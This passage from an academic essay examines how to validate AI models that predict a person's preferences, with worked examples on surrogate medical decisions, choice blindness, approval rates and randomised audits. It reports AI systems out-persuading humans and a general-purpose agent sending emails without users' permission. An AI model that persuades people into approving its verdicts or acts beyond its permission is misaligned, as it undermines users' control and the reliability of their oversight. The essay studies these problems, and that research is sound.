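Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before her paper appeared, but together with their original proposal it suggests a reply. In the 2024 proposal, they wrote that preferences are likely to be "encoded (if only implicitly)" in what a person has written and done. In the 2026 defence, they added that researchers cannot settle by argument how well a predictor would work, and should compare the available methods by experiment.

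The reply depends on cases between Marchegiani's two, in which the record contains many weak clues but no clear statement. Suppose S left ten remarks about illness, dependence and religion, and each one has a 60% chance of pointing towards her real preference about tube feeding. Seven suggest that she would refuse it and three that she would accept. If the remarks are independent and both preferences were equally likely beforehand, the odds of refusal are

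$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{7-3} \approx 5 \text{ to } 1$$

Her husband might not reach this conclusion from reading ten inconclusive remarks returned by the retriever. A predictor that combines the remarks could be more useful than the remarks alone, so the first half of the dilemma does not cover every case.

However, the developer could not get the 60% from S's own record, because she never decided about tube feeding. The developer would have to use other patients to estimate how well such remarks predict that decision. The evidence would still be S's own, but the step from it to her choice would rest on population statistics, which is what Marchegiani objects to. This objection may also rule out relying on S's husband, since he would use his experience of other people to interpret what she said. If his doing so is compatible with respecting S, it is hard to see why a statistical version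 of the same step would not be.

Existing results modestly support the reply. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews helped the model even with questions whose answers were neither stated nor implied in them. But the language model in Ahn and colleagues' analysis of Twin-2K-500 missed most of the stable signal specific to each question. So there seems to be some indirect evidence to use, but language models have not used much of it.

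Marchegiani and Earp and colleagues also cite Park and colleagues' study in the dispute. Marchegiani says it shows that models inferred preferences correctly 84% of the time, and Earp and colleagues give an accuracy of about 85%. Both figures appear to be normalised accuracies, but the model predicted fewer than 70% of the participants' answers correctly. Marchegiani is right that the study put interviews in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, but her complaint about lost context applies mainly to fine-tuning. A model that receives S's messages in its prompt can also receive their dates and recipients, and it could work from passages that a retriever finds.

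Researchers could test Marchegiani's argument directly by recruiting patients who can still answer and dividing the scenarios by whether the patients' records contain a clear statement about them. Some relatives would predict the patients' answers unaided, others with the retrieved statements, and others with the predictor's output. The argument implies that retrieval will do at least as well as the predictor where there is a clear statement, and that the predictor will do no better than population statistics where there is no relevant evidence. The researchers could also run the predictor without the patient's records. If its answers stayed the same, the records contributed nothing to them, but a change might reflect only the patient's style of writing.

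Such a test would show how the methods compare in accuracy, but not whether accuracy is enough. A patient could help settle the second question in advance by agreeing to a prediction based partly on statistics. Maya can do the same by telling her agent whether it may infer her wishes from indirect clues or must show her brother something she said.

### Why later accuracy stays unknown

A predictor that did well on competent patients could still fail after they lost capacity. Earp and colleagues give several reasons why nobody could usually detect this failure. The patient can no longer answer questions and may have left no record of what they thought about the treatment. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can confirm the prediction. A patient who recovers can comment, but illness may have changed their view or, in some cases, changed them so much that it is unclear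 whether they can speak for their former self. Balch and colleagues add that survivors are subject to hindsight bias, and that current practice is to treat the patient's last stated wishes as the ground truth.

Checking a model's recommendations against what patients later say would also be one-sided. Suppose a model recommends life-sustaining treatment for 50 patients and withholding it for another 50, and is right about 40 in each group. Some treated patients recover and say what they would have wanted, but those who die after doctors withhold treatment cannot. An evaluator who scored only the survivors' answers would learn nothing about the recommendations to withhold treatment, and a model that always recommended treatment could look just as good.

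Earp and colleagues accept that no test removes these problems. They propose testing predictors on competent people, as in the studies of surrogates, and where possible on people who are close to losing capacity. The model would use only data from before these patients lost capacity. Researchers would then compare its predictions with what the patients said shortly before the loss and, if they recovered, afterwards. This would be a stronger test than asking healthy volunteers, because the patients would know more about the illness and have more reason to take the question seriously. It would still leave a gap between the last recorded answer and the decision.

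Balch and colleagues suggest predicting how patients will rate their own lives after treatment instead. Doctors might use such predictions to infer whether a patient would want the treatment. They reviewed 68 studies that applied machine learning to these ratings in patients with capacity, mostly after orthopaedic and spinal surgery. One common measure was the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome, such as a clear improvement, above a randomly chosen patient who did not. On this measure, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the best results averaged 0.78. Only one of the 68 studies tested its model on outside data.

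These ratings are attractive because they can be checked, but they measure a patient's later satisfaction, while substituted judgement depends on what the patient would choose. A man might refuse an operation that would leave him paralysed, receive it anyway, and a year later rate his life as good. A model that predicted this rating would be right about his satisfaction but wrong about his choice.

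### Treatment preferences that change

Wilkinson and colleagues describe a girl of 12, based on a British case from 2008, who refuses a heart transplant although doctors expect her to die within months without one. She understands the consequences and says she will not change her mind. The real patient, Hannah Jones, later accepted the transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad to have changed her mind. A model that predicted refusal would have passed any test given the week she refused, but it would have been wrong about her eventual decision. One adolescent's case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a person can be certain about a treatment and later change their mind.

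Nine of the 15 participants in the ACPAgent workshops changed at least one of their preference settings within a single session. What they valued in daily life stayed fairly stable, while their goals of care and their tolerance for pain and cost changed more, especially after a scenario raised a new difficulty. One woman lowered both tolerances from 5 to 1 on a ten-point scale after reading about long-term dependency and a nursing home. Sim and colleagues found that some participants used the settings to steer the agent's next answer, so not every change was a change of mind.

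Participants' decisions about CPR depended heavily on the situation. Only four of the 15 made the same choice in all five scenarios. Someone can reasonably want CPR during a treatable infection and refuse it in the last weeks of life, so these changes need not be inconsistent. But they limit how well a preference recorded for one situation can guide decisions in another. Balch and colleagues note that advance directives typically cover resuscitation, intubation and hospital admission but leave out complex choices about feeding tubes or long-term ventilation. A surrogate who applies a directive to one of the omitted choices is predicting how the patient's view would change with the circumstances.

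If people predict their own preferences badly, tests based on those predictions can be circular. Suppose most healthy people overestimate how bad life with a particular disability would be, and say they would refuse treatment that left them with it. A model trained on their answers will predict refusal, and will score well when tested on the answers of other healthy people. But it could be wrong about what many of those same people would want once they had the disability. The test would not reveal this, because its answers contain the same error as the training data.

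Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a proposed "digital life model" that would try to correct such errors. It would combine a model of the person's present values with evidence comparing how similar people expected to respond to the situation with how they responded when they reached it. The evidence would have to come from people who kept their capacity, since only they can report both. Developers would also have to decide which people and situations were similar enough, and a patient's view may depend on conversations with a particular doctor that are unlike those in any earlier case.

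Maya's evaluator can collect this kind of evidence directly, because she can still answer questions. The evaluator could ask her in January whether she would lend her cousin money again if he asked, then record what she does when he asks in March. Repeating this with several decisions would show how often her predictions match her choices and whether her errors follow a pattern, such as expecting to be firmer with relatives than she is. If she usually gives way after predicting she would refuse, her statement that she would never sell the farm is weaker evidence of what she will do when the care home's bills arrive.

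## The person's later endorsement

If nobody knows in advance what Maya will want for the farm, the agent can propose a settlement and ask what she thinks of it. An evaluator can record her view at four points, and each record is evidence about something different.

| Measurement | What Maya is asked | What her answer bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Her own answer | What to do, before she sees the model's verdict | What she would say now, or what she would really choose if her answer takes effect |
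| Approval on first sight | Whether she accepts the agent's settlement | Whether she will go along with it, which is weak evidence about all three targets |
| Approval after reflection | Whether she still accepts it after a month with the accounts and the case against it | What she would endorse after reflection |
| Approval after living with the result | Whether she is content a year after the sale | What she endorses by then, with values the sale may have changed |

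Only the first measurement is independent of the model. Suppose Maya would have leased the land, but the agent proposes selling two fields. She likes the idea, turns against it when her father objects, lets her brother go ahead anyway, and a year later is glad that he did. The same prediction is wrong by the first and third measurements and right by the second and fourth.

### The case for asking

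An evaluator can collect endorsement without a recorded answer, so it can be used for a novel dilemma, where a held-out test is impossible. It also gives the model credit for an acceptable settlement that Maya would not have chosen herself. The agent might even find one she prefers to her own idea, such as a sale to a buyer who would let her father stay in the house.

The other argument is that Maya has authority over the agent because it acts for her, so her refusal should stop the sale however good the model is. People who try such systems seem to want this arrangement. One participant in Sim and colleagues' end-of-life workshops wanted the AI to suggest and the person to decide. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, helped 12 people in the UK build agents that represented their views on household energy. At the outset, all 12 preferred an agent that would advise them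 and act only with explicit permission.

Maya's approval is enough permission to go ahead because she has the authority to give it. But it may not be good evidence that the model predicted her well, which matters if the agent will cite her past approvals as a reason to act alone next time.

An approval rating can also miss a person's objection to how a result came about. Students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave a general-purpose agent five tasks. They generally rated its results as successful, but several regretted that it had acted without their permission, especially when it sent emails. Maya should therefore be asked separately whether she endorses the settlement and whether the agent should have been the one to decide it.

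### Choice blindness

Psychologists have tested whether people notice when someone attributes to them a choice they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when later reports were included. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked very different. Some justified their choice by features that only the substituted face had. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

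The effect also appears with moral opinions, which matter more to most people than faces do. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles and others rated issues then in the Swedish news. The original wording of some statements was on a slip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant turned the page, revealing a version underneath with two of the statements reversed. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read these answers aloud and explain them.

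Participants corrected about half of the reversals, but 69% accepted at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged the recorded explanations, and by their ratings 53% of participants argued at least once for the opposite of what they had first said. Some of the missed reversals involved strong opinions. The undetected reversals moved answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and participants missed 31% of reversals even when their original answer had been a 1 or a 9. Participants who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice a reversal.

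Other researchers have repeated the experiment with different material. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers about campaign issues before a Swedish election. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, did the same in Argentina with 56 people face to face and about 3,100 online, of whom some 2,500 received altered answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI replies, a task developers use to train language models, and swapped four of each person's choices. The main challenge to the earlier findings is *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), which measured participants' pupils and recorded what they said.

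| Study | What people had chosen or rated | Altered answers they noticed or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | The more attractive face | 13% at once, at most 26% in all |
| Hall and colleagues (2012) | Moral principles and issues | About half |
| Hall and colleagues (2013) | Swedish election issues | At most 22% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, face to face | Argentine election issues | 40% |
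| Rieznik and colleagues, online | Argentine election issues | 45% |
| Wu | The better AI reply | 9% |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, first experiment | The more beautiful photograph | 56% at once, 92% in all |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, second experiment | Faces | 60% at once, 72% in all |

In the first of the pupil experiments, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer swapped 8 of their choices. Ten of them never objected, but afterwards those ten picked out an average of 6.7 of the 8 swaps, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils widened after swaps they did not report at the time, much as they did after swaps they reported. Many of these people therefore knew what they had chosen and kept quiet. The result was weaker with faces, where participants identified only 29% of the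 unreported swaps afterwards, so keeping quiet does not explain all the unreported swaps.

The dispute matters less to an evaluator than to psychologists, because the record shows approval whether Maya fails to notice that the agent's verdict differs from her view or notices and says nothing. The remedies differ somewhat, since people who notice but keep quiet may speak up if the evaluator asks directly and makes it easy to object. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable, so Maya may object less to an agent with a reputation for being right. But a direct request is unlikely to be enough. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* describes people who accepted choices they had not made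 even after researchers told them to watch for this.

The comparison with Maya is imperfect. Participants in these studies had already given an answer and could in principle remember it, whereas Maya has never answered the question about the farm. She therefore has no earlier answer to check the agent's verdict against, though she also has no reason to defend the verdict as her own.

People do not accept everything they are told about their own views. In Argentina, experimenters altered participants' questionnaires and then told them that their answers placed them closer to the candidate they opposed. None of the 56 people interviewed face to face changed their voting intention, in contrast to the Swedish result. Maya might likewise defend a principle that the agent attributes to her and still refuse to sign the contract. The online participants were also less confident in altered answers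 than in unaltered ones, even when they did not correct the alteration. So asking Maya how confident she is, as well as whether she approves, could reveal some approval that she does not fully mean.

### When the agent explains itself

An agent normally gives reasons for its verdict, and language models are good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had prepared for weeks and stood to win cash prizes, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking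 to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

Those systems had instructions to persuade people about public policies. Maya's agent may have no such instruction, and she knows far more about her family than most people know about a policy. But an agent asked to justify a verdict usually gives a long list of points in its favour, and quantity seems to be what made the AI systems persuasive. They wrote 294 words per reply on average, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had practised against the AI but was still as persuasive as they were, so short explanations reduce the problem without removing it.

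A simple formula shows how much this can inflate approval. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the model's verdict matches the answer the person would have given alone, and let $q$ be the share of contrary verdicts that people accept anyway. If they approve every verdict that matches,

$$\text{approval} = a + (1-a)\,q$$

In the workshops by Sim and colleagues, participants accepted 9 of the 19 recommendations that differed from their own choice, so $q$ is about 47%. If people accepted a coin-flipping agent's contrary verdicts at the same rate, they would approve of 74% of its verdicts overall. Nineteen cases are too few to estimate $q$ precisely, but any value near one half makes high approval easy to obtain.

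Asking Maya whether she trusts the agent would not reveal the influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI system argued for a particular outcome and tailored its case to the user. Tailoring changed how people ranked the options but did not correspondingly change how they rated the system. Their rankings moved towards its position even though they could tell when it drew on their personal circumstances. An agent with a value model has more personal material to draw on than most agents.

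This also affects approval after reflection. A month of thought improves on a first reaction only if Maya hears something besides the agent's arguments in that month. She could read a case for keeping the farm that is as long as the case for selling it, or talk to her father and her brother before she talks to the agent again. If the agent supplies all the material, her considered approval may only reflect that it had more time to persuade her.

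### People who judge agents made to represent them

Fell's study comes closest to Maya's situation because each participant judged an agent that spoke for them. A language model wrote a description of each person from a survey about their values, personality and home. The participant corrected the description in an interview, answered three questions about energy policy or household energy, and saw the agent's answers to the same questions. Where their answers differed substantially, Fell revised the description and ran the agent again. Later, participants and agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

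Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when agents and owners answered the scenarios separately, some agents took the same side as their owner on every scenario, while others took a different side on nearly all of them. No agent chose the neutral option, though people sometimes did. One proposal was to slow the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on it, the agent supported the proposal and the owner opposed it. The participants worried about needing the car in a hurry.

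The high ratings are easy to understand, because participants never saw the comparison on the new scenarios. By the end of the interview, they had mostly seen answers that either matched theirs or that Fell had adjusted until they did. Each participant also saw only their own agent, so none of them could tell that the agents were unusually alike. The agents matched people best when most people agreed with each other, which is also when the personal description mattered least.

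Some of the agreement arose because the person shifted toward the agent's position. One participant favoured a discount that would depend on when people used electricity, since it might stop them watching television all day. The agent pointed out that some households would struggle to change their habits, and the participant then said that it had captured "everything that I would want". The participant may have learned something, or may have wanted to sound considerate. The approval looks the same in both cases, and an evaluator who had not recorded the participant's answer first would have counted the agent's answer as an accurate prediction. Fell notes that people had few settled views on these subjects, so their separate answers are not a stable standard of truth either.

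A study of twelve people is too small to estimate how common this is, and Fell does not try to. The study does show that involving Maya in building her model, which is sensible for other reasons, cannot also serve as a test of the model.

### Experiences that change the values used to judge them

Approval after living with the result avoids some of these problems, since a year of consequences gives Maya information that no argument could. The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015), she argues that people cannot rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like, because nobody knows what having a child is like for them until they have one. In *Transformative Choice* (Paul, 2015), she adds that such an experience, which she calls transformative, often changes people's preferences as well.

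In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. You consult his followers, and they all think you should clearly accept. They are sincere and know what the life is like, but they judge it as vampires, so their approval is weak evidence about whether accepting would serve the values you have now.

Most replies deny that the experience is so hard to foresee. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that new experiences resemble familiar ones, which often gives people enough partial knowledge to estimate how desirable a new one would be. Sharadin, in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You’re Expecting*, argues that what an experience will be like depends on facts people can find out about the experience and themselves. Richard Pettigrew treats the unknown value as one more uncertainty of the kind decision theory was designed to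 handle. Paul (2019) answers that someone can have this kind of information and still not know what the experience is like. For example, a blind man who is told that green will be his favourite colour once he can see still won't know what seeing green is like.

The replies are fairly convincing about the farm. Maya has never lived without the land, but she has moved house, lost people and talked to neighbours who sold, so she can form some idea of what it would be like. Nursing her father at home for years might be a better example of what Paul has in mind. But the replies mostly help predict how Maya will feel afterwards. They do not settle whether those feelings are the right standard for a decision she has to make now.

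For validation, the awkward possibility is that she would approve of whatever happened. Suppose that a year after a sale she would be content, having grown used to a flat in town, and that a year after keeping the farm she would also be content, having grown closer to her father. Her approval would then provide no evidence that the model chose correctly. An evaluator can observe only one of the two years. Luck adds to the trouble, because a fall in land prices after the sale would make her gladder of it without saying anything about her values. (The same problem affects patients who change their minds about a treatment after receiving it.)

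Separating the questions partly solves this problem. Before the sale, Maya can write down what would make her consider it a mistake, such as her father asking repeatedly to go home. A year later, she can say whether that has happened, whether she is content, and whether the decision was right given what she knew at the time. If she is content even though her father asks every day to go home, her standards have probably changed, and the evaluator should not credit the model with predicting her original ones.

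### Showing some people the opposite verdict

A control group can measure how much approval depends on the verdict's content. Imagine 200 people, each with a value model and a two-option dilemma. A random half see their model's real verdict. The others see the opposite verdict, also credited to the model and argued equally well. Suppose 85% of the first group approve and 60% of the second. Since 60% approve even when the verdict is reversed, only the 25-point difference reflects its content. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 13 to 37 points.

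The two figures also allow a rough estimate of accuracy. By the formula above, approval of the real verdict is $a + (1-a)q$. The opposite verdict matches the person's own answer in the remaining $1-a$ of cases, so its approval is $(1-a) + aq$. Adding the two gives $1 + q$, and subtracting them gives $(2a-1)(1-q)$:

$$1 + q = 1.45 \;\Rightarrow\; q = 0.45, \qquad (2a-1)(0.55) = 0.25 \;\Rightarrow\; a \approx 0.73$$

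A model with 85% approval would have predicted about 73% of people correctly. If both groups had approved at the same rate, whatever that rate was, the estimate would be 50%, which is chance level. The calculation assumes that people in both groups accept contrary verdicts equally often. That assumption could fail if the model errs mainly on close calls, where people would accept either option.

Some people may accept a contrary verdict because they find both options acceptable, not because they are suggestible. A third group could help distinguish these cases by reading both verdicts, with no mention of a model, and marking each as acceptable or not. If 30% marked both as acceptable, much of the 45% would reflect tolerance rather than deference.

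For a single principal, the evaluator would have to randomise dilemmas instead of people. Maya might see the model's real verdict on 20 invented dilemmas and the opposite verdict on another 20. With the same approval rates, the interval for the difference would run from about zero to 50 points, which is too wide to be very useful. The method works better for testing a type of model across many people than for certifying one person's model.

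Olson, Cyr and colleagues did something similar in *Emulating future neurotechnology using magic*. They convinced participants that a sham machine could read attitudes from the brain, and gave them positive or negative feedback at random. Around 80% of people in both groups offered reasons why the feedback made sense. Because the feedback was random, any of those explanations would have misled an evaluator who took it as evidence of accuracy. The feedback shifted the attitudes people expressed but not how much they donated, which is another reason to prefer records of what people do.

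The control deceives half of the participants by giving them a false statement of what the model predicted, so it needs ethical review beforehand and a full debriefing afterwards. Hall and colleagues' 2012 debriefing is a reasonable pattern. They asked increasingly specific questions about whether anything had seemed odd, then demonstrated the paper slip and explained how it had reversed the person's answers. They remarked that participants might otherwise have kept the reversed opinions, and Wu cites experiments in which such changes carried over into later choices and voting intentions. Because the changes can last, nobody should run the control on a live decision. If Maya approved a false verdict about the farm, a debriefing after the contract was signed would come too late.

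The evaluator could reduce the deception by telling participants at the start that some verdicts will be reversed and explaining at the end which ones were, though the warning may make them more critical than they would be in ordinary use. Alternatively, the developer could build two models that fit Maya's record equally well, find dilemmas on which they disagree, and choose at random which verdict she sees. This requires no false statement, because every verdict comes from a model of her, but it compares the models only with each other and not with the truth.

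### Auditing a random share of live disputes

A random audit avoids the deception and uses real decisions. When a dispute arises, the agent stores its prediction. A random draw that neither Maya nor the agent controls then selects a fixed share of disputes for audit. Maya decides the audited disputes before she sees the agent's prediction, and her decision takes effect. The agent handles the rest as usual.

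Suppose the agent handles 200 small disputes a year, over bills, visits and who drives their father to hospital, and the draw selects 40. If its prediction matches her decision in 30 of them, its estimated accuracy is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%. The estimate applies to the disputes the agent faces because the 40 were drawn at random from them. Her decisions have real consequences, so the audit is also evidence of what she would choose in real situations. If her views change during the year, later audits will detect the change.

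Other ways of picking cases don't have this advantage. An agent that refers only difficult disputes to Maya learns how accurate it is on those, but nothing about the disputes it was wrongly sure of. Waiting for complaints is worse, because she can complain only about errors she notices and is willing to mention.

The audit can also measure how much seeing the verdict affects her judgment. Suppose Maya reviews the other 160 verdicts as the agent delivers them and approves 144, or 90%. Because the draw was random, the two sets of disputes should differ only by chance. The 15-point gap between 90% approval and 75% agreement therefore estimates how much approval overstates accuracy, with an interval from about 1 to 29 points. Some of the gap will come from settlements she would not have thought of but honestly finds acceptable. To estimate that part, the evaluator can show her the stored prediction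 after each audited decision and ask whether it would also have been acceptable, although by then she may want to defend her own decision.

Contested disputes deserve a higher audit rate, provided that someone sorts the cases before seeing the predictions and the evaluator corrects for the difference in rates. Of 200 disputes, let 180 be routine and 20 contested. The draw selects 10% of the first kind and half of the second, and the model is right on all 18 routine cases and on 6 of the 10 contested ones. Pooling them gives 24 out of 28, or 86%. Each audited routine case stands for ten disputes, however, and each contested one for two, so the correct overall estimate is

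$$\frac{18 \times 10 + 6 \times 2}{200} = 96\%$$

The agent's permission to settle contested disputes alone should depend on the 6 out of 10, not on the 96%.

Audits have drawbacks. Maya has to decide the selected disputes herself, which is the work she wanted to hand over. Her answers will also vary, so even a perfect model would not match all of them. And the verdicts she sees in other disputes may gradually bring her own answers closer to the agent's. If she began by deciding every dispute herself, without seeing any predictions, the evaluator would have a baseline from before this could happen.

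No audit is possible when the principal cannot answer, and an audit done before an illness would cover only decisions the person made while healthy. A milder form of the problem arises when Maya is out of reach, such as on a plane or in hospital. The disputes the agent has to settle then may be more urgent than the ones she can decide herself, so accuracy on her decisions may not carry over to those disputes.

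Auditing the model is also difficult when disputes are rare. If Maya has three contested disputes a year and decides all of them before seeing the prediction, collecting ten will take more than three years. Even if the model is right about all ten, its true error rate on such disputes could be as high as 26%. A dispute like the one over the farm may happen once in her life. To audit the agent's prediction, Maya would have to decide the dispute herself, and she would then no longer need the agent to decide it.
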